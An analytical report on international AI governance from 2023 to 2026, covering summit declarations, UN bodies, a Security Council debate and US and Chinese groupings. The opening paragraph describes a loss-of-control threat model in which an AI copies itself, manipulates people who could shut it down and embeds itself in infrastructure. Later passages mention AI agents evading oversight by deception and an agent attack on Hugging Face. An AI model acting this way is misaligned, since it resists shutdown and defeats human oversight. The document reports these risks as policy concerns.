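People who hold the **extinction** view expect equally powerful AI but think its makers will lose control of it. A system might copy itself onto other computers, manipulate the people who could shut it down, or become so embedded in armies and power grids that nobody dares to turn it off. They think it would then take energy and land for its own goals, and humanity would die out or lose power for good.

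People who answer no to the first question hold the **replacement** view. They expect AI to do human tasks faster and more cheaply, as earlier machines did, while states and markets survive. The dangers they see are unemployment, concentrated wealth, manipulation and decisions that nobody is responsible for. They disagree widely about whether the result will be good.

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is close to the dominance doctrine. To hold that doctrine, he must believe that AI will be both overwhelmingly powerful and reliably obedient. His policy fits it less well. According to The Week, he lifted some controls on exporting AI chips, but a president who expected the winner to rule the world would be unlikely to sell chips to his main rival. He also treats AI as an ordinary technology when he praises data centres for bringing jobs and lower taxes.

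China's push to spread AI through its economy fits the replacement doctrine, but the warnings about loss of control from its standards committee, TC260, are much closer to the extinction doctrine. Britain's AISI accepts the extinction doctrine's premise that nobody can yet guarantee control, but it does not predict extinction. Most of the EU's AI Act treats AI as an ordinary technology, with an exception for the most capable models. India and most of the governments that asked the United Nations for computers and training also fit the replacement doctrine best.

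An important weakness of the scheme is that it has no separate doctrine for cyberattack and biological misuse, the dangers that governments most widely recognize, or for accidental military escalation. An engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid requires only a capable model and a malicious person, not superintelligence or loss of control. Amadori and colleagues mention biological weapons mainly as something a dominant power might acquire.

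The categories also overlap, as the authors concede. They cite Amodei in all three, for wanting democracies to win, for estimating a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, and for an essay on AI's economic benefits. The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company. They argue for urgent international coordination, so their labels are not neutral.

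### Which explanations hold up

Economic stake and position in the AI race best explain which governments resist slowing AI development. These two factors fit the responses to Amodei's appeal, France's change of position in 2023 and the fact that no American president has imposed limits. Their effects cannot be separated, because the leading countries also have the most money invested. Attitude to international bodies best explains which governments reject a treaty. Trump's attitude predates the AI debate, so it is more likely to be a cause than most other factors.

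Leaders' beliefs and advisers explain the timing and tone of policy better than its direction. Trump's White House changed course in 2026 when Mythos appeared and an adviser left, but it chose voluntary measures that let the race continue. Public opinion is the weakest of the seven explanations so far. Lobbying probably mattered in France, but nobody can isolate its effect in the United States.

These judgements rest on comparing about ten governments. That is too few to separate seven explanations, which can combine in 128 ways even if each is simply present or absent. In the United States, several causes push policy in the same direction, since it has the leading companies, the largest investments and a president who dislikes international rules. The causes also influence one another. Investment may have shaped Trump's beliefs, and his beliefs certainly encourage investment. Comparing governments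 is better for ruling out a single cause than for measuring how much each one contributes.

Control of Congress will change in January 2027 while the president and the American lead in AI stay the same, which will allow a cleaner comparison than any of these.

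## What happened to the AI safety summits as views moved apart?

Between 2023 and 2026, the AI summit declarations gained signatories but stopped mentioning catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries signed a warning about it. In 2026, 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety".

| Summit | Who backed the text | United States | China | Mention of catastrophic risk |
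|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "severe risks" from help with weapons and from models that evade oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | None |

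### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, governments singled out cyberattacks and biotechnology as areas of concern, and agreed that deliberate misuse, or developers failing to control a system, could cause serious harm. The summit produced no promises to limit AI, but it achieved something by getting the United States and China to sign the same description of the danger.

The summits' emphasis was already broadening beyond safety in Seoul, six months before Trump won his second election. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that put innovation and inclusion next to safety. But ministers also issued a longer statement that described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. They warned of models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. France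 and India signed this statement, but China, which took part in the summit, did not.

Sixteen companies, including some from the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made the most concrete promises in Seoul:

1. Each company would decide what level of risk from a model was intolerable.
2. It would assess its models against that level and add safeguards to stay below it.
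3. It would not develop or release a model at all if the safeguards were not enough.
4. It would publish its method before the next summit.

The companies chose their own limits, but governments meant to set shared ones at the Paris summit. TVC News (2025) reports that governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to define red lines there, meaning "risk thresholds that would require mitigations at the international level". California and the EU have since passed laws with duties similar to the companies' promises, but governments have never agreed on the thresholds.

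### Why Washington and London refused in Paris

The French government called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The Wire's *Paris AI summit India urges global standards* gives the title of the final text as "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The statement listed six priorities, including reducing digital divides and making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Governments commended the earlier summits' work on safety but set no red lines, and the only harm from AI they singled out was damage to the integrity of information. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

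The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement on 11 February 2025, for nearly opposite reasons. The statement called for closer international cooperation to "promote coordination in global AI governance". The Wire, citing an unnamed official in the Financial Times, reports that this language deterred the Americans. One anonymous official is weak evidence, but the explanation fits what Vance told the summit that day about foreign governments and American companies.

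Britain objected that the text did too little. Starmer's spokesperson said it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to TVC News. Downing Street also said it would only sign up to initiatives in the national interest. A tougher passage on national security might have suited both Britain and the United States, but France could not have satisfied both governments, because clearer commitments on global governance would have made the text less acceptable to Washington.

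It is hard to know how far to believe the reason Britain gave. Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week, which is consistent with wanting more emphasis on national security, but also with wanting to please an American administration suspicious of the word "safety".

### What 90 countries could sign in New Delhi

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, along with the EU and IFAD, a United Nations agency that finances farming in poor countries. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Press reports give lower totals because governments kept joining. There were 88 endorsements on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

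The declaration is mostly about sharing AI's benefits, through cheaper access to computing, training for workers and help for science. In its section on secure and trusted AI, governments said only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised industry-led measures and a shared library of testing tools. The text is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

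No warnings about risk were removed from the declaration of India's AI summit at the last minute. A draft dated 10 February, which the EU circulated to its members' officials (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), is almost identical to the final version. India delayed releasing the text by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). If any government asked for warnings to be removed, it must have done so before 10 February, and the draft does not identify it.

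It is clearer what the New Delhi Declaration left out than why. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (DFRLab, 2026) points out that the declaration also contains no enforceable safety standards and does not mention the UN's new scientific panel or its planned dialogue on AI governance. It also notes that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either.

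Companies promised less too. In New Delhi they agreed to publish anonymised data about how people use AI, and to test their models better in under-represented languages. These steps are useful, but they don't require any company to hold back a dangerous model. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

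Washington signed without changing the position it had taken in Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and complained of "risk-focused obsessions". He welcomed the shift in the summits' focus from safety to action and then impact, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concluded that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher, telling AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

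Kratsios also compared AI with nuclear power, which he said many countries had abandoned for decades out of fear. Fear did hold nuclear power back in some places, but France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors that need a licence and are open to international inspection, so strict rules and rapid adoption can go together.

Britain's signature is harder to explain than America's. If Starmer's government refused the Paris text because it was vague about governance and national security, it should have refused the New Delhi text, which is vaguer about both. Ministers may have lowered their expectations of the summits, or signing may have been easier once the Americans had agreed to sign.

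### The report that Washington would not endorse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared without American backing eighteen days before the New Delhi declaration. The United States had backed the first edition in January 2025. Bengio said American officials gave feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final one. His account comes from Time magazine, as relayed in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) by Equitable Futures, a blog that campaigns for stricter rules. Time could not establish whether the officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international cooperation in general.

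The New Delhi signature makes a general withdrawal less likely. In the same month, the administration refused a document about risk and accepted one that left risk out. However, it had commercial reasons to please India. The two countries signed their own declaration on 20 February, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

Washington's refusal to endorse the report made little practical difference. Bengio called it largely symbolic, since the report did not depend on American support, and he presented the findings in New Delhi as planned. Endorsing it would have carried a political risk, because officials who call the risks speculative would have put their government's name to evidence that other countries could quote when asking for rules. Equitable Futures understates this risk when it argues that Washington had nothing to lose by endorsing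 a report that imposes no policies.

The loss may matter more in later negotiations. Countries that endorse a shared assessment can start by discussing what to do, but an American negotiator can now dispute the evidence first, even though American scientists helped write the assessment. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

### The network of testing institutes

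The summits also led to a network of government bodies that test AI models. The leaders in Seoul agreed that their countries' institutes should cooperate, and the United States formally launched the network in November 2024. Its members include Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the EU. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name left out the word "safety", as did the New Delhi declaration two months later.

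The network's work has changed less than its name. Its members run joint exercises in which each institute tests the same AI system and they compare methods. Exercises in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for hacking ability. This work is slow and technical, but any agreement would need it, because two governments cannot enforce a common limit if their tests produce different results. In March 2026 Brookings noted that the American centre still convened the network.

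The members disagree about what the tests are for. Kraus notes that when the Trump administration renamed the US institute in 2025, it told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU, also a member, can by law fine American developers. The US and the EU can share measurement methods without resolving that conflict, which probably explains why the network has lasted longer than the summits' focus on risk.

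### The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the EU, went through the same change. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The code covers testing for biological threats and evaluating the risk of "self-replicating" models, and companies can report to the OECD on how they follow it. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, has said the code "built heavily upon" promises companies had already made to the White House.

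At the Alberta summit in June 2025, the first since Trump returned to office, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, according to Kraus, does not contain the word "safety". Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

France hosted the next G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with the leaders. The G7 issued nine declarations. In one, it called for a safer internet for children, with chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and joint measures against AI-generated abuse images. The leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, Tanner and colleagues report, although the G7 had updated the process's reporting framework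 a month earlier. Less than four weeks after the summit, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The code survives, and companies still report on it. Without the leaders' attention, though, a company that ignored it would risk very little.

### American pressure or the hosts' own plans?

The Trump administration is an obvious possible cause of the change. It refused to sign the Paris text, mocked the concerns in it and then signed a text that avoided them. Kraus ranks its influence first among several causes. The G7 is better evidence for this than the summits are, because its membership stayed almost the same while the presidency passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and France. Its texts changed the year Trump returned, and France did not restore the old emphasis a year later.

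The timing doesn't fit this account well, however. The Paris text had already dropped catastrophic risk when Washington rejected it. American diplomats could have pressed for cuts and then refused to sign anyway, but a simpler explanation is that France did not want to focus on the subject. Kraus notes that France began planning its summit before Trump's election, when it had already turned against binding rules for general-purpose models. Hosts also want to attract investors. Companies promised hundreds of billions of dollars around the New Delhi summit, which Brookings considered more of a trade show than a policy conference.

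India's emphasis on access matches what it had told the United Nations in 2025 and what most governments asked of the UN in 2026. But Indian ministers had accepted warnings about risk before. In July 2024 they hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD. The meeting's declaration (GPAI, 2024) acknowledged "emerging risks and challenges", particularly from advanced systems, including safety, security and malicious use. At the Paris summit, which he co-hosted, Modi also called for "governance and standards" to manage risks.

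India's priorities explain why the New Delhi text was mainly about development, but not why a sentence like the one from 2024 was missing. Most likely, India wanted as many signatures as possible, above all the American one, and wrote a text that Washington would accept. In that case, nobody would have had to demand the sentence's removal. This is an inference, and a record of the negotiations before 10 February could prove it wrong.

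According to Kraus, G7 texts between 2016 and 2022 mostly praised AI's benefits and mentioned its risks in passing. The alarm of 2023 and 2024 followed the release of ChatGPT and may turn out to be the exception. If fear of a new technology brought governments to Bletchley, the incidents of summer 2026 could bring them together again without a change of president.

### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, just before or after the UN telecommunications agency's annual AI conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the organiser is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory,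 until 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

The Swiss government set out its plans for the summit on 12 August 2026. It uses the word "safe" again, but about the use of AI, and doesn't mention frontier models, loss of control or the thresholds that governments promised in Seoul. Amodei called for a slower pace a month later, so the government may yet add to its plans. It says it wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue and shared roadmaps that outlast the event.

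The Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and will not include a meeting of heads of state or government, to save money, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. So leaders who want to sign something on catastrophic risk would have to wait for Burnham's G20 summit in Manchester five months later. Officials and scientists could use Geneva to prepare for the Manchester summit, for example by agreeing which tests a frontier model should pass.

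Whether leaders attend may matter less than which countries send officials with authority over companies. China was almost absent from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, although it endorsed the declaration. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States and China that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". He was describing leverage rather than fairness, and in terms of leverage the list of 90 countries is a poor guide to how much a summit can achieve. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

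## What have the United Nations and the rival US and Chinese groupings achieved?

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting about how to govern it, and the Security Council has formally discussed AI at least four times. None of this has produced a rule that a government or a company must follow. The United States and China have each gathered a group of countries around their own technology, but neither group is known to have made any promise about catastrophic risk.

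| Body | Who belongs | What members must do | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Nothing | Assesses it, apart from military uses |
| Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing | One subject among several |
| Security Council | 15 countries | Its decisions can bind every UN member, but it has set no rules on AI | Main subject in September 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | No clear commitments on AI | None known |
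| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, with 35 behind its AI statement | Nothing binding | None known |

### What resolution 79/325 set up

UN members promised the panel and the meeting in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text of September 2024. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and nobody has a veto, kept the promise in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. According to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*, this was the biggest effort yet to rein in AI. That is true of the number of countries involved, but the resolution gave neither body any power over them. The system runs in a yearly cycle:

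1. The Secretary-General calls for nominations and proposes 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints.
2. The experts review existing research and publish an annual report, with shorter briefs on particular subjects in between.
3. Governments discuss the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with companies, academics and campaigners.
4. The Dialogue's co-chairs summarise what they heard, and each government decides for itself whether to change its laws.

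The resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI, which helps explain why the panel's first report had no chapter on AI in military decisions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, confirmed in Kommersant's *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026) that neither the compact nor his own mandate covers military matters.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 despite American opposition. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate objected that the UN was overreaching, which is an argument about who should assess AI rather than about how dangerous it is. Losing the vote did the United States no harm, since two Americans sit on the panel and the panel has no authority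 over the US government.

### A panel that gives no advice

Bengio co-chairs the AI panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Tanner and colleagues report that they deliberately make no policy recommendations, because they think these would politicise the evidence. The UN's climate panel follows a similar principle, but governments approve the summary of each of its reports line by line. This is slow and lets governments weaken the text, but it makes the findings harder for them to disown. Governments do not approve the AI panel's text, so its experts can work faster, but any government can ignore what they write.

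On 21 September 2026, less than ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, the UN panel circulated an unedited brief that used the attack as evidence about losing control of AI agents. The next day, Guterres opened the General Assembly's high-level week with a call for "responsible pacing". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" of control less than an hour later. The panel got its evidence to leaders within a day, but Trump, who has the most influence over the companies concerned, had already made up his mind.

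UN officials do not all share the panel's emphasis. Gill told Kommersant in October that the greatest risk was growing inequality, and that he did not think AI could destroy humanity by itself because it was ultimately mathematics and software. He did list human control among his concerns and said governments might accept binding commitments in areas such as autonomous weapons. But Gill, the UN official closest to the subject, would be a rather lukewarm ally for diplomats seeking a UN treaty on loss of control.

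It is also unclear how long the panel and the Dialogue will last. Gill calls the panel permanent, while Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion said it had a three-year remit. Both may be right if the three years are the members' term. The participants also pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Gill said earlier discussions had taken place in small groups that left many countries out. At the Dialogue, all 193 UN member states could speak and shape the agenda, which covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

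The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's technology department, warned against a race to the bottom and stressed the need for independent science, Tanner and colleagues report. Strickland's presence suggests that Washington wants to monitor the Dialogue, even though it voted against the panel that informs it.

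Delegates could compare laws, put positions on record and pass ideas to the next session, but they could not adopt a treaty, set a safety standard or order an inspection. At the opening, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries, renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030, and controls on autonomous weapons. These were appeals, and most had little to do with catastrophic risk.

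Some of the Brookings participants thought this was the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Both could be right, because a government that cares most about access to AI might count a fair hearing as progress, while one worried about loss of control got nothing it could act on.

The same week, the UN's telecommunications agency held the first meeting of its AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. At the agency's summit, China's CAICT launched an initiative to pool methods for testing AI models. The initiative is more modest than the Dialogue, but it may prove more useful for safety if it makes countries' tests compatible.

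The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, the month before the Geneva AI summit. By then Guterres will have left office, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for a renewal.

### Why the Security Council is different

The Security Council is the only UN body that could make AI rules binding on all countries. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. In 2004 the Council used this power to pass Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle do the same for AI models that help people make such weapons.

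The UN Security Council has so far only held discussions on AI. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023, where the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, chaired it.

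At the third meeting, held by South Korea in September 2025, many leaders were most concerned with AI in war and with Africa falling behind. According to the United Nations summary, Greece's prime minister wanted the Council to "govern the age of AI" as it had once taken on nuclear weapons. Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal weapons that work without human control. By September 2026, government experts in Geneva had agreed on a report with a working definition of such weapons, but not on a treaty.

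### 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and made loss of control much more central to the meeting. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the meeting and invited four people from outside government to speak before the members did.

**Yoshua Bengio** had told the Council in 2025 to plan for dangers such as losing control "even if their probability is small", according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). This time he said they were "real and imminent", The Indian Express reports. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted licences for frontier AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports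 in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing would go further than the EU's AI Act. His panel makes no recommendations, so this was his own view. He also runs LawZero, a non-profit that researches safe-by-design AI, so he has a stake in that proposal, though not an obvious commercial one.

Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. He proposed common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of vital services to share warnings. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he told the Council. Taken strictly, his condition might stop OpenAI from building its next model, because the UN panel found that nobody can guarantee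 that agents will follow instructions. Whether the condition would bind anyone depends on who judges the evidence, and Altman did not say who would.

Dario Amodei, speaking by video, said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for governments to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's promises, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that affect global security. The ban would be the easiest to sign, partly because it would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited countries from developing such weapons by any means since 1975, but has no system for checking compliance. An AI agreement would add to the convention if it required governments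 to make developers block their models from helping with such weapons and test whether the blocks work.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, spoke as the victim of the July attack. He wanted companies to share full step-by-step records of what their agents do, and suggested making this mandatory. Investigators would then not have to rely on a company's own summary. He was more worried about a few companies and countries holding powerful AI than about powerful AI itself, and he warned against science-fiction imagery. His company hosts open models, so wider access suits its business.

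The governments were further apart. Barrot came closest to what Amodei had asked for in his September essay. He said AI development must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged countries to write rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted safety, openness from companies and better preparation for accidents. He said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Miliband spoke two months before Burnham described his Manchester Compact.

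Michael Kratsios, for the United States, told the UN Security Council that fast progress was no reason to pause development or create global governance structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. He wanted the Council to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise, and said talks must not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he listed steps his government had already taken, including testing with AI companies and a clearinghouse for software flaws, and told the other members to legislate for their own people as Americans would for theirs.

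His point about understanding is sound, and it supports the common tests that Altman and Amodei wanted. His advice about national laws works less well for harm that crosses borders. The same day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York about one such case, the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that closed technology clubs endangered global security by splitting the world into incompatible standards, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Most developing countries can agree with that without taking a view on loss of control. He did call for technology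 giants to submit to legal regulation, but that is an easy demand for a government that can already compel its own companies.

Russia's deputy representative, Alexander Repkin, objected to holding the discussion in the Council at all. He said Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to impose rules that protect their lead in AI. According to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), he preferred specialised UN bodies, naming one for computer attacks and the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, and said any dialogue must work by consensus among governments. Neither body deals with a company losing control of its own model or a novice using a model to make a pathogen.

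Repkin called human control the main way to reduce the risks, but said each country should decide what form it takes. Russia's record on human control is mixed. In October Kommersant's interviewer cited a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the United States and Russia had got a requirement for it removed from a draft UN resolution on autonomous weapons. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* reports that a year before Repkin spoke, his colleague Dmitry Polyansky had warned the Council that an AI race could pose existential risks "like the arms race". Polyansky also thought it too early for the Council to take the matter up, so Russian diplomats have at times acknowledged the danger while consistently opposing Council involvement.

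### Why the Council adopted nothing

The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of development, the Polish broadcaster RMF24 noted. France had circulated a concept note for discussion, and the people with the most detailed proposals had no vote. Two permanent members, either of which could have vetoed a resolution, opposed a larger role for the Council. Kratsios feared any global authority over American companies, and Repkin feared a Western one. Even a formal statement by the Council's president, which is weaker than a resolution, needs the agreement of all 15 members.

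Even a friendlier Council would have struggled to act on much of what the speakers wanted, because it lacks the expertise. It has no staff who could write a test for a frontier model, for example. The Council is better suited to handling emergencies and imposing prohibitions, and the proposals closest to that role were Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons and the notification of serious incidents.

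Incident reporting had the widest support. All four invited speakers asked for it in some form, Miliband and Fu Cong both spoke of preparing for emergencies, and even the United States was about to demand faster reports from companies at home. But a state that learns of a software flaw from an incident report can also exploit it, so rivals have good reason to hesitate.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

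Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation.

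The signatories have agreed to found an organisation, which is a real legal step. But participants in the Brookings discussion saw no clear commitments in the agreement and considered it largely an "optics exercise", Tanner and colleagues report. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. They were speaking within days of the signing, under rules against attributing remarks to individuals, and the new organisation may acquire duties later. China offers to help members build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". According to the participants, it has so far delivered that help more through open models than through diplomacy.

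China's economic planners published a cooperation plan at the same conference, with security governance as one of its eight areas. It is unclear whether this covers loss of control of AI, which Chinese standards writers take seriously, or mainly the security of data and networks. An organisation that exists to share AI would have trouble telling its members to wait for the technology.

### Pax Silica

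The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths, the metals that electronics makers need. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten joined at the second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

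At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which commits them politically to a pro-growth approach to AI. More countries signed it than belong to Pax Silica, so a government could back the statement without joining the supply-chain group. Neither the statement nor the Pax Silica text is known to mention catastrophic risk.

The State Department offered three grants for Pax Silica of between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. They would pay for a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. Several of the Brookings participants thought the sum was small given the initiative's ambitions and complained that there was no public roadmap.

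Pax Silica's organisers designed the port system for trade, but it could also matter for safety. Verifying a limit on training large models requires knowing roughly where the advanced chips are, and a reliable shipping record would help. However, a record of shipments between partners would not cover the chips that China makes for itself.

Many members seem to have joined to get access to AI technology. Tanner and colleagues note that after the US government held up Anthropic's Fable 5, signatories to the US grouping wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models. The countries that signed in Shanghai also expected to receive technology, so both groupings reward members with access that a strict safety rule might restrict.

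### An agreement without Washington or Beijing

The UN panel's estimates of computing power give a rough idea of how much an agreement could cover. If every country except the United States joined, the agreement would cover about 25% of the power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. If only China stayed out, it would cover about 85%, and if both did, about 10%.

On those figures, Pax Silica would be the best foundation for a safety agreement that left out either the United States or China. Its members include the United States, which has most of the computers, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. They could make access to chips depend on safety tests. But the United States would have to lead this, and Trump argues that America is in a race with China and should not accept limits that China escapes. Xi could order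 Chinese laboratories to follow the rules of China's organisation, but those rules would not reach OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The General Assembly could bypass the United States and China, since it can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did this for nuclear weapons, and 122 countries adopted a treaty banning them in 2017. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty may strengthen the stigma against the weapons, as its supporters argue, but it has not eliminated any of them. If countries that train no frontier models adopted a ban on dangerous AI training, the countries that do train them would probably not join, so the ban would not stop them.

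Countries without frontier developers could achieve more by setting rules for their own markets. One country can require foreign companies to report intrusions by their AI agents, but if several dozen did so together, American companies that refused would risk losing many more customers. Even then, the rule could not stop a company from training a model that escapes the company's control.

The Brookings participants doubted in July that the September General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving open-weight models. Their doubts proved justified in the Assembly's opening week. Xi arrived at the White House the day after the Council met.

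## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. American officials say that Trump and Xi also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military actions. No known agreement between the two countries limits the AI that either may build.

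| Date | Meeting | What came of it | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views | Both governments, separately |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for a dialogue on AI | China's Foreign Ministry |
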